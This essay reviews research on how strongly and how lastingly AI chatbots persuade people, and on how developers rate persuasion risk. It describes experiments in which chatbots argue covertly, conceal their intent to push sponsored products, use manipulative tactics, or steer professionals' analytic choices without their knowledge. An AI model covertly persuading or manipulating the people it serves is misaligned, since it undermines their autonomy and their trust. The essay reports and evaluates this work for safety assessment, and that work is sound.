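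A stronger test would randomly assign people to have either weeks of ordinary conversations with an assistant or none, then have the same assistant argue for a policy with everyone. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, one group used an unmodified chatbot and then had an openly persuasive conversation. But no group had that conversation without the eight weeks of use, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier use made the conversation more persuasive.

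## What happens when an everyday assistant argues quietly for weeks?

In most persuasion experiments, the researchers choose the subject and participants discuss nothing else. In daily life, people use an assistant for whatever they need, and a policy comes up only if they raise it. Kalla's preregistered experiment with 3,160 people tested persuasion in this everyday setting. In the first condition, participants spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up. In the second, they spent eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot. In the third, they used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

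The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved attitudes. The last column is for a question about the policy with two possible answers.

| | Shift in attitude | Shift on the two-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of quiet argument.

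The estimated stealth effect is so small that the true effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and everyone finished, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for initial attitudes could cut it to about 0.05 if those attitudes predict the final ones well. With the wider margin, the true effect could be as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

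### Reach or durability?

The two figures cover different periods, because the stealth arguments were spread over eight weeks, whereas the overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use. If Kalla measured the overt conversation's effect right afterwards, as most survey experiments do, the comparison shows how much persuasion gets through to people in ordinary use, but not whether overt or stealth persuasion lasts longer.

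The size of the overt effect, 21 pp, suggests that it was measured immediately after the conversations. Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect, 15.5 pp, minutes after conversations about tuition fees, and it had fallen to 6.9 pp five weeks later.

The gap would probably be smaller in a later survey, but not gone. In the 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the effect of the overt conversation would still be 0.14 standard deviations, four times the stealth effect. If only 14% remained, as in the ten-month follow-up of 2026, it would be 0.05. The stealth effect would also shrink once people stopped using the assistant.

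### Why was the effect so small?

When an assistant argues only if a policy comes up, its average effect is roughly the product of three numbers:

effect = share of people who raise the policy × effect of the arguments they then meet × share of that effect left at the final survey

The table uses the overt effect of 0.36 standard deviations as the benchmark for a full-strength argument. The percentages are invented, and all four combinations give a result close to Kalla's.

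| Explanation | People who raise the policy | Strength compared with the overt conversation | Share left at the end | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely came up | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.036 |
| Hidden arguments were weak | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.036 |
| The effect faded | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.036 |
| A mixture | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.036 |

An average over the whole group cannot distinguish between these cases, but other experiments make some of them more plausible.

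The most likely explanation is that the policy rarely came up. Someone could use an assistant every day for eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and survey experiments practically guarantee that people receive the message. In their second study, people had to stay on the chatbot page for at least 30 seconds. *DeliberationBench* gave participants a ready-made opening message about their assigned topic, which they could edit or send unchanged.

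People engage with politics once someone else raises the subject. In the 2025 British experiments, participants earned their fee after two exchanges with the model, yet they continued for seven on average. Boredom with politics is therefore less likely to make the arguments less persuasive, but the experiments don't show how often people would bring up a policy unprompted.

Weak arguments are also plausible, though secrecy itself probably wouldn't weaken them. Revealing a chatbot's aim tends to reduce persuasion, and a hidden persuader avoids that loss as long as nobody notices it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the group that saw the chatbot's instructions moved less than the group that did not. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found something similar with economic beliefs. In that experiment, 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation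 with GPT-4.1 about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that "Buy American" policies increase national wealth. A warning that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%.

Few people notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them, at least when they are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books with a chatbot's help and picked one to receive. When the researchers instructed the model to push sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, and 17.9% detected any persuasion. When the model was also told to conceal its intent, detection fell to 9.5%. These participants still chose sponsored books much more often than those whose chatbot only displayed them.

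But an assistant can make fewer claims if it has to hide its argument. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and they lost much of their advantage when their messages were shorter. An assistant that slips a remark about taxes into advice on a household budget has room for one or two claims before the argument becomes obvious. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, the model could recommend sponsored books without changing the subject, because the whole purpose of the conversation was to choose a book.

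Decay alone is unlikely to explain Kalla's result. About 30% of a shift remains after eight weeks on the power curve that fits the British policy studies. If everyone in the stealth group had met one full-strength argument on the first day and none after that, an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations should have remained. That is three times what Kalla measured and close to the upper limit of the rough range above. Any later arguments would have increased the expected effect.

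Fixed opinions cannot explain the result either, because a single open conversation moved attitudes to the same policy by 0.36 standard deviations.

### Telling the explanations apart

Records of the conversations would settle much of this. The modified chatbot behaved differently only after the policy had come up, so it could not have influenced whether someone first raised the subject. Researchers can therefore compare people who raised it at least once in the stealth group with those who did so in the unmodified group, while keeping the benefit of random assignment. An effect near 0.36 among these people would mean that the policy came up too rarely, while an effect near zero would point to weak arguments or decay.

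The comparison would be feasible even if few people raised the policy. If a tenth did, each group would have about 105 people, and the margin of error would be about 0.27 standard deviations, which is just small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.36 from no effect.

A comparison within the stealth group between people who often discussed the policy and people who seldom did would be less reliable. People who talk about economic policy every week probably know more about it and may hold firmer views, so a difference between the two could reflect who they are instead of what the chatbot told them.

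To tell whether a small effect at the end of the study comes from weak arguments or from decay, researchers need to control when people encounter the arguments. They could randomly assign some people in both the stealth and unmodified groups to ask their assistant about the policy in week one and others to ask in week eight, then survey everyone at the end. Among people who asked in week eight, the difference in attitudes between the two groups would show how persuasive the hidden arguments are. Among those who asked in week one, it would show how much of that effect remains after seven weeks.

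### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

Unlike Kalla's stealth assistant, an ordinary assistant has no instructions to argue, but it still has to choose which facts and considerations to mention, and these choices could favour one side.

Models often give reasons for what they say. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on subjects such as mental health, marketing and politics, using opening questions adapted from Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments on the same Reddit posts. The models' most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of their replies.

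The label covers encouragement, evidence and appeals to logic, so a good explanation of anything would probably qualify. No humans took part in the simulated conversations, so these figures do not show how often replies change people's attitudes.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the effect on voters. They first compared the positions of 43 models with those of American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models looked moderate overall, mostly because their strong positions on different subjects cancelled out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

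In a preregistered experiment, the researchers then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Across all conversations, opinions moved towards the model's measured position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Models explicitly instructed to argue one side moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without such instructions, but the researchers detected no effect when the models conversed naturally.

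Before the experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues set the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and the confidence interval for the natural conversations excluded it. This is stronger evidence than simply failing to find an effect, because it means that any effect of an ordinary conversation on the issues they tested is smaller than that threshold.

An experiment on a single topic had a different result. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Before and after, the 616 participants rated on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. The researchers instructed one version of the model to maintain that it had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far, and they assigned a third no position. They did not instruct any version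 to persuade. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which let the researchers separate the model's effect from the effect of thinking about the topic.

The version with no assigned position moved opinions in a pro-feminist direction. The other two each moved people towards their assigned position, but the pro-feminist version moved them further. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already has a pro-feminist lean and produces better arguments for positions that match it.

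They also looked for a link between persuasion and sycophancy, which they define as reinforcing a user's opinion without really challenging it. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, but sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, though it did affect how people experienced the conversation. How agreeable an assistant seems is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it has influenced the user.

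The two studies can both be right. Aldahoul and colleagues combined results for several models and issues, so a real effect on one issue could disappear in the average if the others showed no effect. Frantzi and colleagues chose one model and one subject on which it appears to have a clear lean. They also used speech, which may persuade differently from text. They measured opinions right after the conversation, so the shift they found may have been brief.

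*DeliberationBench* also raises the possibility that some influence from ordinary assistants resembles learning. The study compared how opinions changed after people talked to a model with how they changed in deliberative polls, where groups of citizens discuss policies in depth and answer the same questions before and after. Views tended to move in the same direction in both settings. This agreement doesn't prove that the changes were for the better, but it makes it harder to treat every shift after an ordinary conversation as manipulation.

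In all of these experiments on people, the researchers again chose the topic. An assistant that changes people's opinions about feminism in a ten-minute discussion will not have that effect on someone who never mentions the topic.

### Does persuasion happen in ordinary use?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reached a similar view a week earlier for a different reason. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade experts, so if this ability worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very persuasive but argues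 that turning that ability into real influence may be harder.

Kalla's experiment is better evidence for this position than the absence of visible effects. A shift of 1 percentage point would be almost impossible to notice without a randomised comparison, yet among ten million users it would amount to 100,000 people. Political scientists needed thousands of interviews matched to local advertising schedules to trace the brief effects of campaign advertisements, even though everyone knew the advertisements were airing.

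Kalla's argument also applies only to people who do not seek out persuasion. Someone who asks a chatbot to make the case for a policy, or to help them decide how to vote, has started something close to the overt conversation, so survey experiments may predict the effect on that person quite well. How much these experiments overstate the effect on the public depends on how many people ask such questions, and that number may rise before an election.

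People who are still worried can reply that an eight-week study of one economic policy and one custom-built assistant cannot show how years of use affect opinions on many subjects. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, argues that small nudges, such as presenting facts selectively or embedding assumptions in an answer, can compound into considerable influence. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that the effects of the nudges accumulate faster than they fade.

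The total effect after a year would depend heavily on how quickly each shift fades. If every eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total would reach roughly 0.22 after a year, well over half the effect of Kalla's overt conversation. If only 30% of the accumulated effect survived each eight-week period, the total would level off at about 0.05.

Arguing about more subjects would add less to the overall effect than one might expect. Suppose an assistant shifted opinions on 20 policies by 0.034 standard deviations each, all towards the same party. If opinions on any two of these policies had a correlation of 0.3, people's average position across the 20 would move by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The larger worry is probably subjects on which quiet argument works much better than it did in Kalla's experiment.

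People may be easier to influence when they don't have an opinion yet. Kalla's participants already had a view of the policy, and the stealth assistant argued against it. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which participants read short summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. The researchers chose obscure events because they expected a short text to have less influence on people with fixed opinions.

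The most striking evidence of quiet influence comes from professional work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For these and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know the researchers had assigned its preference.

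On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Predictions based only on the agent's leanings on those decisions were right for 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

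This experiment measured choices between two reasonable methods, not lasting attitudes, and some participants may have gone along with the agent without being convinced. It also guaranteed that every relevant question would come up, because the specialists had to answer them all to finish the task. The result is therefore compatible with Kalla's. An assistant's hidden lean can have a large effect on a decision it is helping someone make and almost no effect on a political opinion they seldom discuss with it.

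Neither experiment covers an assistant that pushes people further towards what they already think. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long-running field experiment on ordinary AI use, predicts that frequent users will become more extreme if assistants mirror their politics, and that hostility between political camps will fall if assistants offer balanced information and counterarguments. To detect the first effect, researchers would have to track how far apart people's views are, because the average would stay the same if left-wing users moved left and right-wing users moved equally far right.

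## What does persistence change in ratings of persuasion risk?

Companies that release language models can rate how dangerous a model's persuasive ability is, just as they rate its ability to help with hacking or weapons. The published ratings are based on opinions measured minutes after a conversation, on simulations without human participants, or on no persuasion test. They can overstate the risk, because most of the shift in opinion may fade before it matters, or understate it, because people may return for more conversations or act on their new opinion straight away.

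### What companies and regulators check

OpenAI used to rate persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The highest level in the first version, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. Instead, the company relies on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. thezvi accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society,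 but argues that OpenAI should still track it.

Regulation has brought manipulation back into developers' risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess. It lets them choose the tests and doesn't require any follow-up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and with a Californian law, covers all four risks. It defines three tiers of severity for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may address the risk better than tests before release. Monitoring can identify someone who uses a model to run an influence campaign, but finding out whether the campaign changed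 anyone's mind, and for how long, also requires surveying the audience.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a danger level, though it too is exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and severe harm is likely to result. The word "interactions" is compatible with testing repeated use, but the framework doesn't specify how many conversations to test or how long to wait before measuring the change.

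The experiments behind Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro took place in single sessions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five rounds and rated it again. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Everyone then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

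On public policy, the model changed more people's beliefs and got more signatures than the cards did, but it didn't get more donations. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. The results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so a rating from one country may not apply in another.

The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear, and gave another version only a goal. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies on public policy and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions usually changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often. A developer therefore can't count manipulative phrases as a substitute for testing the model with human participants.

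A follow-up would be hard to add to these studies. Each session ended with a debriefing (Google DeepMind, 2026) because the supplements, funds and charities did not exist. A survey a month later would measure the persuasion that remained after the researchers had corrected it.

Anthropic has two relevant policies. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, last updated in May 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, sorts risks into tiers and is the only one of the two that covers manipulation.

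Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, report what the models can produce. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 run influence campaigns in a simulation. A version without training to refuse harmful requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic notes, however, that the test appears saturated, meaning it is too easy to separate strong models. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that an earlier model's score was the average share of 70 success criteria it met in each scenario. The card for Claude Opus 5 includes a new multi-turn test of election integrity, in which Anthropic counts failed and borderline responses. No voters take part in any of these tests, so the tests can't measure whether opinions change or how long a change lasts.

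### Too high and too low

In the experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues estimated the chatbot's effect at about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The immediate estimate is roughly right for a vote the next morning, but it is more than double the effect for a vote the following month.

OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that fails a test today may succeed with better tools. With persuasion, the immediate effect of one conversation is larger than the effect that remains a month later but may be smaller than the effect of several conversations, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

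Decay also matters less when people act at once. Someone who posts a ballot an hour after a conversation has already voted, even if their view changes back by election day. Hackenburg and colleagues measured immediate action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations of about seven minutes, a model tried to persuade each person to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and tree protection. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

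Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, people had also raised money for the organisation behind the petition and could redirect it to another charity. Those who had discussed the petition were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money with the organisation.

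Attitude ratings would have been a poor guide to which version of the model collected the most signatures. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it was the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others added 23.7. A developer that tested only attitudes might therefore conclude that the fact-based version was the most concerning.

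The correlation between effects on support and effects on signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few versions of the conversation to compare. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8 respectively, so a moderate correlation is possible. The strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Attitudes may still predict behaviour to some extent, but people rating persuasion risk shouldn't assume that they do.

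Signing is easy, and the participants were paid for their attention. A rating of 19.7 points would therefore be too high for a more demanding action, or for people who are free to leave the conversation.

### How many people are still persuaded on the day?

To turn the effect of a conversation into an estimate of harm, a developer needs to know how many people will have it and when their opinion will matter:

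people still persuaded = people reached × conversations each × immediate effect × share left on the day that matters

A shift in average ratings can't be converted directly into votes, so the immediate effect here has to be a change in the share of people who support something. The example below assumes that a campaign gets a million people to discuss a referendum with a chatbot, and that support rises by 15 percentage points. Conversations with recent models raised support on policy questions by about that much.

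| | Vote the next day | Vote ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations each | 1 | 1 |
| Immediate effect | 15 pp | 15 pp |
| Share left | 90% | 14% |
| People still persuaded | 135,000 | 21,000 |

The 90% is an assumption, because the chatbot experiments did not measure attitudes after one day. The 14% comes from the 2026 British follow-up, which had a plausible range of about 3 to 26%. Under that range, between 4,500 and 39,000 people would still be persuaded after ten months. The follow-up measured average ratings, and the effect on the share of people who support a policy may fade somewhat faster.

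Far fewer votes would change in a presidential race. Conversations about Harris and Trump changed the share choosing a candidate by 2 or 3 percentage points, so the million conversations would change about 18,000 to 27,000 votes if the election were the next day and about 3,000 to 4,000 if it were ten months later.

If the campaign asks people to sign a petition instead, decay no longer affects the result. An effect of 19.7 points would produce 197,000 additional signatures, all of which would remain ten months later.

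Earlier conversations count for less because their effects have had longer to fade. If people have three conversations a month apart, with the last on the day before the vote, about 90% of the third conversation's effect remains at the vote, along with 40% of the second's and 29% of the first's. Together they count as 1.6 conversations, not three, which gives about 240,000 people instead of 405,000. If people also tire of the arguments, the total is lower still.

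Reach, the number of people who actually have the conversation, is usually the least certain of the four numbers. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for talking to it, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, 113 million people would have to see the advertisement to produce a million conversations. An assistant that people already use avoids this problem, but in Kalla's eight-week experiment, unobtrusive arguments from such an assistant barely changed political views. Developers can estimate reach better than outside researchers because they can check how often users bring up a policy or an election.

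### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues included reach in their assessment by calculating the cost of persuading one person. They divided the price of a conversation by the chance that it changes someone's position.

Unpaid conversations with people recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Offering participants a dollar lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey takers, lowered it to about $2.39. With an effect of 5 percentage points, one conversation in 20 gains a supporter, so the cost per persuaded voter was $74, $53 and $48, respectively.

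For traditional campaigning, the researchers used the price of online video advertisements, which campaign professionals put at $50 per 1,000 viewings. In the survey experiment, a video of a teacher had the same 5-point effect as the chatbot after five weeks. But participants had to watch the video, so the researchers assumed that its real-life effect would be 1% as large, or 0.05 points. This gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

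The framework handles decay better than most ratings because it uses the effect after five weeks rather than the 13 points measured immediately. The table shows the costs under other assumptions. The ten-month row applies the 14% from the British follow-up to both the chatbot and the video, though nobody has measured the video's effect after that long.

| Assumption | Chatbot | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
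| As published, with 5 points left after five weeks | $48–74 | $100 |
| Immediate effect of 13 points | $18–28 | $38 |
| 14% of the immediate effect left after ten months | $131–202 | $275 |
| Five weeks, with advertising at 14% of its survey effect | $48–74 | $7 |

Decay raises the cost of persuading someone, but if the effects of the chatbot and advertising fade at the same rate, their relative cost stays the same. In this experiment the two effects did fade at the same rate, at least for the first five weeks.

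The discount applied to the video's effect for real life matters much more. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large that effect would be outside a survey. The median answer was 14% of the survey effect, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median, advertising would cost $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They applied no discount to the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge that this may make the chatbot look better than it is, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than those recruited through Meta.

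In this framework, "persuaded voters" also include people who now support lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, even if they still vote for the same candidate as before.

The risk depends on how many people a method can reach as well as on its cost. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade 5,500 people. The researchers estimated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000. Newer models might be more persuasive. The earlier study found no consistent difference between a chatbot and short campaign advertisements, but in Chen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, four chatbots immediately raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video.

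### Would a ranking of models survive a follow-up?

The benchmark is the most direct comparison of leading models' persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025. Each participant discussed either the tuition policy or a $15 federal minimum wage with a model. In the second experiment, the model always argued against the participant's existing view. The researchers asked about the policy again right after the chat and did no later follow-up.

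The table combines the second experiment's results for both policies. The first column is the increase in the share of people who agreed with the model's side. The next two columns separate models instructed only to persuade from models instructed to use information. The last column assumes that 40% of every model's effect lasts for a month.

| Model | Immediate effect | Plain instruction | Information instruction | After a month, at 40% |
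|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 | 13.7 | 4.7 |

Even the ranking of models by immediate persuasion depends on their instructions. GPT-5 comes first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. A rating that uses only one instruction could therefore underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

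If all the models lose the same share of their effect, their ranking stays the same and the gaps between them shrink. Grok would overtake Claude only if Claude kept less than 63% of the share that Grok kept, for example if Claude kept 30% of its initial effect and Grok kept 48%. GPT-5 would need a much smaller advantage to draw level with Claude, such as keeping 42% while Claude kept 35%. The 2025 British study found a gap almost that large between two sets of chats with the same model, GPT-4o, which kept 36% and 42% of their effect.

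No experiment has compared how long the effects of different models last. The ten-month British follow-up included six models, but its published result combines them. The closest evidence compares AI with other sources of persuasion. AI's effect stayed larger than that of human persuaders for ten months, and the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video faded at the same rate. Both results suggest that a large initial advantage tends to last, but humans and videos differ from models in too many ways for these results to show how two models would compare.

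The models persuade in different styles, which is a reason to doubt that their ranking would hold over time. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Attitudes shifted more in conversations that urged people to do something, such as call their representative, while the use of sources and numbers made almost no difference. GPT-5 urged action unusually often when given the plain instruction. If the effect of such urging fades faster than the effect of factual arguments, GPT-5 would fall in the ranking after a few weeks. This is speculation, but a benchmark that measures attitudes only right after the chat can't rule it out.

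A follow-up would also have to be large. On the minimum wage, Claude's immediate effect was 6.0 points larger than Grok's and 2.2 points larger than GPT-5's, and each model's effect had a standard error of 1.4 points. If 40% of the effects remain after a month, a third of participants don't return and the groups are equal in size, the experiment would need about four times as many people as the benchmark had for an 80% chance of detecting Claude's lead over Grok. It would need about 30 times as many for the same chance of detecting Claude's lead over GPT-5. A follow-up could realistically separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not order the models in the middle.

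### A test that a developer could run

Current evaluations leave out how much of the effect remains, whether repeated conversations add to it, and what people do straight away. A better one could measure all three by randomly assigning people to four groups and having each person hold three conversations, a month apart.

| Group | First conversation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
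| Early | Persuasive | Neutral | Neutral |
| Late | Neutral | Neutral | Persuasive |
| Repeated | Persuasive | Persuasive | Persuasive |

Participants would rate the policy before and after every conversation, and again one week after the first conversation and six months after the last. Comparing the early group with the control group would give the effect after a week, a month, two months and eight months. Comparing the repeated group with the late group immediately after the third conversation would show whether the first two added anything, because both groups would have just heard the same side.

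The six-month survey determines how many people the test needs. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, the power curve that fits the British studies predicts that about 1.8 points will remain after six months. If adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, 1,090 people in each group would have to finish for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Allowing for 30% drop-out, the developer should recruit about 1,600 per group, or 6,400 in all, which is about the size of the benchmark's second experiment. Without the adjustment, the standard deviation would be 25 points and the test would need almost three times as many people. Detecting the effect after one month would take only 220 people per group.

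A large AI company could easily afford the study. Chen and colleagues estimated that a conversation on Prolific costs $2.39, so the 19,200 conversations would cost about $46,000. The extra surveys and higher payments to bring people back would add to this.

Drop-out is the bigger danger, and the 30% figure for it may be optimistic, since only 29% of those who registered for the Italian study of four weekly conversations made it into the final sample. The developer should check whether people who return reacted to the first conversation in the same way as those who don't, and publish bounds as well as the main estimate. It should also commit to an analysis plan in advance, because a company has an interest in finding that its model's influence fades.

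To measure action, the test could offer a real petition to a random half of each group straight after the third conversation and to the other half only at the six-month survey. The first half would show how many people act while the effect is fresh, and the second would show how many still act later. Separate halves are necessary because signing might make an opinion last longer.

The persuasive conversations should use accurate arguments about real policies, so that researchers don't have to correct claims about an invented product before the last survey. Participants should still learn at the end that the model was instructed to persuade them. Testing lies over the same period would be hard to justify, because participants would have to go on believing them for months. For manipulation that depends on false claims, developers may have to rely on a short test and an estimate of how quickly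 the effect fades.

### Models that are gone before the results arrive

The strongest practical objection to the protocol above is that a model may be obsolete before the last survey, which would come eight months after the first conversation. By then, a company may have released several new models. Chen and colleagues started the benchmark's first experiment in August 2025. Newer models came out soon after, and by November the team was running a second experiment to include them. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.5, later that month.

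This is a good argument against delaying a release until the six-month result is in, but a weaker one against collecting that result. A developer can measure a new model's immediate effect before release and multiply it by the share of the effect that lasted with earlier models. If the new model moves opinion by 14 points, and 40% of the effect remained after a month with earlier models, the provisional estimate for one month is 5.6 points. The developer can then use the long surveys to correct the retention figure for the next model.

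The shortcut works only if retention changes slowly from one model to the next, which nobody has tested. Developers could test it by including the same older model in every evaluation. If similar shares of the old and new models' effects persist each time, the borrowed figure is reasonable. If a new model persuades in a different way, the comparison would reveal it, with a rough first sign within a week. Even with 1,120 people per group at follow-up, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more between two models.

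Existing policies allow for results that arrive late. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and says monitoring after release may lead it to update its risk assessments. It also expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms, which is one of its reasons for not recommending stricter security. If the harm takes months to develop, a six-month follow-up survey could still arrive in time to change the safeguards, even if the company has replaced the tested model.
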